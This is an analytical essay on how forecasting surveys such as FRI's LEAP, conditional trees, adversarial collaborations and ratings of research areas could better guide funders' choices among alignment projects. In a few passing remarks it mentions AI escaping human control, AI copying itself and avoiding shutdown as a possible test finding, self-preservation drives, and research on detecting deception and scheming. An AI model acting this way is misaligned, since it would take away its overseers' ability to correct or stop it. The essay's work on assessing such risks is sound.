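The methods that rely on discussion don't need seed questions. FRI could show panelists one another's reasons and ask them to answer again, which might reveal that two people were reading "net impact" differently. But if the ratings then moved closer together, FRI would struggle to tell whether panelists had come to understand the question the same way or were just conforming.

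Forecasts about AI over the next year or two are the obvious candidates for seeds, and LEAP already collects them. Once the outcomes are known, FRI could calculate calibration scores from panelists' low, middle and high estimates, using whatever percentiles those estimates represent. The difficulty is again that many of the outcomes depend on the general pace of AI progress.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that a well-calibrated expert can score very poorly when one surprise affects many seed questions, because the chi-square step assumes the questions are independent. In simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts in a test meant to reject 5%. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

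Suppose AI moves faster than a panelist expected, and her four intervals contain 0, 2, 4 and 4 of the true values for ten seed questions. The statistic is 12.4 and her calibration score is 0.006. If the ten questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, Calleo's simplest correction halves the statistic, and her score rises to about 0.10. The same answers would then give her about 17 times as much weight.

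Adding more seed questions of the same kind has a limited benefit. Calleo calculates that if surprises on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of seed questions is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones.

Independent seed questions could still test the wrong skill, since someone can forecast benchmark scores well without knowing how firms, governments and households will respond to new technology. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had no detectable link with their long-run views.

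Seed questions about the spread of technology would be more relevant. FRI could ask what share of homes in a particular country had electricity in a particular year, or how much output per hour rose over some decade. Panelists might look up historical answers, so questions about official statistics due in the next few months would be safer. At LEAP's usual pace, ten seed questions would take 70 to 90 minutes, about as long as two ordinary surveys.

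### What panelists could estimate instead

Target questions need units too. The table suggests three quantities that FRI could ask about for 2040, each with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

| Quantity in 2040 | What it would capture | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour worked, as a multiple of the 2025 figure | Economic gains, with decades of past data to draw seeds from | Free services, and harms that don't reduce output |
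| Deaths per 1,000 people of each age, worldwide | Better medicine, and also wars or pandemics | Whether people's lives are better or worse |
| Share of the paid hours worked in 2025 that went to tasks AI can now do alone | Automation itself, even if output grows slowly | New kinds of work, and tasks people keep by choice |

The task question needs the most preparation. FRI would have to set a list of tasks in advance and say who will judge whether AI can do them and at what cost. The gap between forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" shows how much such details can matter.

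These questions would also divide the work more sensibly, with panelists forecasting output and analysts comparing the forecasts with history. For instance, a boost the size of Crafts's estimate for electricity, 0.56 percentage points a year, would raise output by about 9% from 2025 to 2040. FRI could then count the panelists who expect AI to add more than that, without asking anyone to remember how much electricity mattered.

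For that calculation, FRI needs AI's share of the growth. It could ask panelists for two forecasts of output per hour, one for the world they expect and one for a world in which AI stays at its 2025 level. The difference between the two median forecasts would be a rough estimate of AI's contribution. FRI could score only the first forecast, because nobody will observe the second world.

Quantile estimates have no upper limit, so a panelist who expects output to grow a hundredfold can say so. But they may not reflect rare disasters at all. If she gives human extinction a 3% chance and otherwise expects steady growth, even her 5% quantile for output per hour could look ordinary, so FRI would have to ask for the probability of extinction separately.

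## Which kinds of question help decide what alignment work to do?

People who fund or do alignment work have to choose between research projects and decide how urgent each one is. Those decisions depend on when they think powerful AI will arrive, whether people will stay in control of it, and how it might do harm, none of which can be worked out from an impact rating. Suppose Nina and Omar both give AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or above by 2040. Nina expects AI that can do most human work by 2030 and thinks it will then spread slowly. Omar expects such AI in 2038 and thinks it will transform society within two years. Nina should want research that produces results by 2029, while Omar could reasonably back a project that needs a decade.

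The rating doesn't identify the danger either. A future where AI escapes human control and one where a government uses perfectly obedient AI to stay in power forever would both be a 10. Research into AI systems' goals looks valuable if the first might happen, but if the second might happen, the same research could even help the government.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists judge a question by its value of information, which is how much better a choice would turn out, on average, if the person choosing knew the answer first. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The invented numbers below show how much good each would do.

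| | Advanced AI by 2030 | Advanced AI later |
|---|---|---|
| Fast project | 10 | 2 |
| Slow project | 1 | 8 |

If the funder gives advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, the fast project is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 and the slow one is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 8 = 5.9, so she should choose the slow project. The two are equally good at 40%, and the fast project is better above that.

If she knew the timing for certain, she would always pick the right project and expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. That is 2.7 more than the 5.9 she expects without knowing, so she shouldn't give up more than 2.7 for any survey about timing.

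Real surveys give only partial evidence. Suppose a question about next year's AI models has a 25% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would raise her estimate to 60%, and a "no" would lower it to 20%. After a "yes" she would switch to the fast project, worth 6.8, and after a "no" she would keep the slow one, worth 6.6. Her average is 0.25 × 6.8 + 0.75 × 6.6 = 6.65, which is 0.75 more than she would expect without asking the question.

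Another question might move her estimate to 38% or 22%, with equal chances. She would learn something about AI, but she would choose the slow project either way, so the answer wouldn't help her make this decision. Neither would any other answer that can't move her estimate across 40%.

### When timing matters

The 40% threshold depends on the payoffs, which are often as uncertain as the date. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques look most valuable if AI arrives soon, while building up AI safety research in China would take longer and looks better if AI arrives late. But work aimed at an early arrival also trains researchers who can turn to other problems if AI comes later. If that raised the fast project's later payoff from 2 to 4, the threshold would drop to about 31%, and at the funder's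 30% the two projects would be almost tied.

Slow research may also be useful early. The forum post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests starting it now so that AI agents can finish it within a couple of years. If this raised the slow project's early payoff from 1 to 5, the threshold would be about 55%. A commenter points out that somebody has to make sure the agents pursue that research.

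*AGI timelines are mostly not strategically relevant to alignment* goes further, arguing that if the same research is best whenever AI arrives, forecasts of the date don't help people choose it. Zach Stein-Perlman replied in the comments that people who work on policy find such forecasts useful.

Some leaders in the field do connect timing with funding. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risks in February 2026 rated whether the community should put more or less into various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average for AI that takes over against human wishes was −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on it, and those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards spending less. But these ratings compared kinds of risk, and the date could matter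 for that comparison while making little difference to someone choosing between two alignment projects.

### Dates, and risks under different scenarios

In the same survey, the median respondent gave AGI, defined as AI able to do more than 90% of 2025's jobs better and more cheaply than people, a 25% chance of existing by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. LEAP's median expert gave it only about a 20% chance by 2039, even with a definition that left out physical work. The two groups disagree by many years, but both are below 40% for 2030, so both would choose the slow project in the funder example. Only the 22% of safety leaders who gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2030 would clearly choose the fast one. The disagreement would matter much more for a project that needed until 2036.

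Dated forecasts are especially useful because they can eventually be checked against what happens. LEAP's panel has underestimated AI's abilities so far, so a funder might reasonably adjust its forecasts. If she raised a 25% chance to 45%, she would switch projects.

A forecast date does not measure danger. In LEAP's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. Experts answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table gives the median expert's answers.

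| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These conditional forecasts help show which scenario deserves the most preparation. LEAP's experts earlier gave rapid progress a 20% chance. If all other progress carried the slow scenario's risk, the total risk by 2100 would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, and rapid progress would account for 2 of those 3.6 points, or 56%. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe should therefore give rapid progress much more attention than a 20% chance suggests. The calculation is rough because it multiplies medians, treats moderate progress as slow, and uses a 20% figure that is a forecast of how panelists will vote.

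The forecasts also don't show how much any research would reduce the danger. A 10% risk could be a reason to spend heavily, or to work on other problems if nobody knows how to reduce it.

FRI also asked about smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, which is a reason to work on reliability and security. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

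Another question was whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 50%. Regulators need tests that can identify dangerous models in order to block them, and an organisation developing such tests could use this forecast to decide how soon to have them ready.

### Early warning signs

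Some questions are useful mainly because their answers show when to change a plan. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and asked for their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Interviewees then named events that would change that probability a lot and were at least 10% likely to happen by a date such as 2030 or 2050. They chose the best event, gave their probability of extinction if it happened, and then named a later event that would raise that probability further. The result is a tree of events that runs from near-term signs to extinction.

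The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise forecasting questions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will seriously restrict people's lives, for instance by imposing asset freezes that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year or by keeping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the chance of extinction would change if it happened or didn't.

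McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average. Learning whether extinction happens would score 100%. Their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response from the authorities, scored 6.3%. The one about restrictions on people's lives scored 3.6%. Among ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, the best score was 0.28%. For questions due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 40.

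The forecasters had a hard task and often spent no more than a minute on a question. There were only eight of them, so one unusual forecaster could change the ranking. The best question also runs until 2050, so its answer may come too late for someone choosing a project in 2027.

They also call their score "value of information", but it measures how much an answer changes beliefs, not how much it improves decisions. The funder's question that could move her to 38% or 22% would remove about 2.5% of her uncertainty about timing. It would score higher than all but two of the tree questions, even though the answer has no value for her decision. A high score is a good reason to look at a question, but a funder still has to check whether the answer would change what she does.

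### What divides sceptics from worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find questions that would bring people with opposite views closer together. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

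The sceptics' and worried experts' views hardly converged. The median sceptic started with a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 0.12%. The median worried expert went from 25% to 20%, and many participants said the arguments weren't the reason for their changes. One of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. A one-point change would make the median sceptic's estimate about nine times as high, but would move the median worried expert's only from 20% to 19%.

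That crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had by 2030 developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments didn't persuade the sceptics, but a real demonstration would, and the worried experts would become less worried if years of tests found nothing. This is a good argument for funding such tests.

Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities weren't strong cruxes. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 (the median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median worried expert 88%). They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median worried expert predicted that AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

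Some experts may also give low estimates of AI risk because they are unfamiliar with the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. They tended either to see AI as a tool that people can control or to see future AI as an agent that may develop its own drives, such as self-preservation.

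Only 21% knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would share some sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that experts overstate catastrophic risks. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than people) thought we can always just turn off badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

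Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that experts overstate the risks was −0.23, so this knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² = 0.053). People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme and naturally know its vocabulary and share its concerns.

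Field tested the explanation more directly by giving people one of four short texts: three warnings about advanced technology and, for comparison, an ordinary news article. None of the texts changed opinions much. They took only a few minutes to read, but FRI's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could summarise the other side's arguments well, and still moved by only 0.02 points. Teaching people the arguments better therefore seems unlikely to remove most of the disagreement. Evidence of what AI systems do would probably help more, at least with people like FRI's sceptics.

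The survey also shows that a broad question can reveal little. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. A funder can't learn much from an expert who holds both opinions without knowing which catastrophes the expert means.

### Rating research areas directly

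A funder could also ask researchers which research is best. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expert Survey* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 researchers they invited rated some of 105 research areas, ideally those they knew well. For each area, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues call the average answers importance and tractability, respectively, and multiply them to rank the areas.

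| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether AI helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception and scheming | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
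| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Controlling who can access AI systems | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

Testing and monitoring scored high, while theoretical work on how machine learning behaves scored low. The exact order means little because few people rated each area. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had answered 3 instead of 5, the area's product would have been 18.4, and it would have fallen from first place to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas because even fewer people had rated them, and advise treating the results as directional.

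The ratings also share the impact scale's weakness of having no units. Two areas could both score 5 for importance even if one would prevent a hundred times as much harm, so multiplying levels of agreement doesn't give the expected benefit of a grant.

The two-year limit favours fast projects. In the funder's example, the tractability rating would measure something like the fast project's advantage, though raters would not be asked when advanced AI will arrive. Research into how language models reason scored the maximum 5 for importance but only 3.5 for tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that work like this may need several years and much more money. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes a similar split in a 2026 agenda that the company wrote with the research organisation RAND and others. The most cost-effective priorities were shared tools and procedures,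 while many of the most important were among the hardest to carry out.

The list of options also affects the answer. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left policy and governance off theirs. The safety leaders could choose up to three of 14 fields, including policy and governance, and they put advocacy and policy near the top. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. A commenter on the forum objected that the organisers had invited people who mostly shared one outlook and had given them memos that favoured some of the winning answers. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The commenter also thought that some respondents had assumed a fixed budget, while others had felt free to ask for more of everything.

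Other groups publish lists that experts agree on, such as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting in May 2026. O'Brien and colleagues say the previous year's edition didn't explicitly rank research directions, so it would have been of limited use to a funder with money for only one project. Ranking the dangers isn't enough either. The Delphi study behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* found 18 risks that could well turn out to be catastrophic, but it didn't identify which of them a grant could reduce.

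A more useful survey would ask experts how much an extra $10 million for each project would reduce the chance of a catastrophe if advanced AI arrives by 2030, and how much if it arrives later. Their answers would supply the payoffs in the funder's table. McCaslin and colleagues propose something similar for policies, which they call risk mitigation forecasts. The estimated reductions would be tiny, perhaps from 5% to 4.999%, and people judge such numbers badly. Nobody could score the estimates either, because we would see only what happens with the funding or what happens without it. Experts might find it easier to say which of two projects would reduce the risk more, though that wouldn't show by how much.

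### The formats compared

| Format | Decision it can change | Can events settle it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratings | How much to spend in total | No | They give no dates, causes or projects |
| Dated forecasts of AI's abilities | Fast or slow projects | Yes | They say nothing about harm |
| Risks under different scenarios | Which future to prepare for | Only for the scenario that happens | They don't show what research could prevent |
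| Conditional trees | What to monitor, and when to change plans | Yes for the warning signs, but not for extinction in time to help | They take many interviews, and eight forecasters are too few |
| Structured disagreement | Which evidence to collect | Yes for the cruxes due by 2030 | It takes weeks and closes little of the gap |
| Ratings of research areas | Which project to fund | No | Few people rate each area, and the ratings have no units |

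A funder using several formats can match them to her decisions. To choose between the fast and the slow project, she mostly needs a date and the payoffs. She could then pick a few warning signs from the trees and decide in advance which would make her switch. Weighting forecasters by past accuracy could help with the date but would hardly help with the payoffs, because nobody has a track record of estimating them.

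### The case for impact ratings

Impact ratings have advantages over the other formats. A panelist can answer in a few minutes, while FRI's structured disagreement takes weeks. FRI can also repeat the question every year with the same wording, whereas precise questions expire or become too easy.

The scale also captures outcomes that the precise questions leave out. On 12 June 2026, two days after LEAP's ninth round closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. FRI couldn't count this as a restriction on a release, because the models were already out. A panelist who expected governments to clash with AI companies could reflect that in an impact rating, whatever form the clash took. If the ratings rose one year and the precise forecasts didn't, FRI would know that panelists expected something its other questions didn't cover, and could ask them what it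 was.

The ratings may be enough for a funder who is deciding whether to spend on AI safety at all. If she thinks a 10% chance of level 9 or above by 2040 justifies a large budget, the experts' 35% and the superforecasters' 31.5% are both above her threshold. Another round of the survey would then be of almost no use to her, because the ratings are very unlikely to drop below 10% in a year.

Mowshowitz makes a stronger claim for the scale in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. He thinks most serious arguments for optimism about AI are really arguments that it won't go beyond level 8, and that few optimists explain how people would fare if it reached 10. He would like them to say plainly that they expect about an 8 but would be very worried about a 9 or more, so that the two sides could argue about whether AI will reach 9.

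FRI's study partly supports him. The median sceptic thought AI wouldn't replace humans as the main force in the world until 2450, which is close to saying that it won't be a 10 for four centuries. But FRI didn't need the scale to find this, because it asked about dates. The sceptics also thought that AI would outperform people at almost all paid cognitive work by 2100, which most people would rate well above 8. Yet they put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about one in 800.

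LEAP's experts don't fit neatly into two camps either. On average, they thought level 8 was about as likely as levels 9 and 10 combined. People who are that unsure have no yes-or-no position to defend on whether AI will exceed level 8.

Mowshowitz's proposed statement has two parts, a forecast of the level and a view about what would happen at level 9 or above. FRI would learn both if it added the question about human control suggested earlier and asked it for levels 9 and 10. Two panelists might both give level 10 an 11% chance but disagree about the chance of humans losing control at that level, with one saying 10% and the other 80%. The second would have a much stronger reason to fund research on controlling AI.
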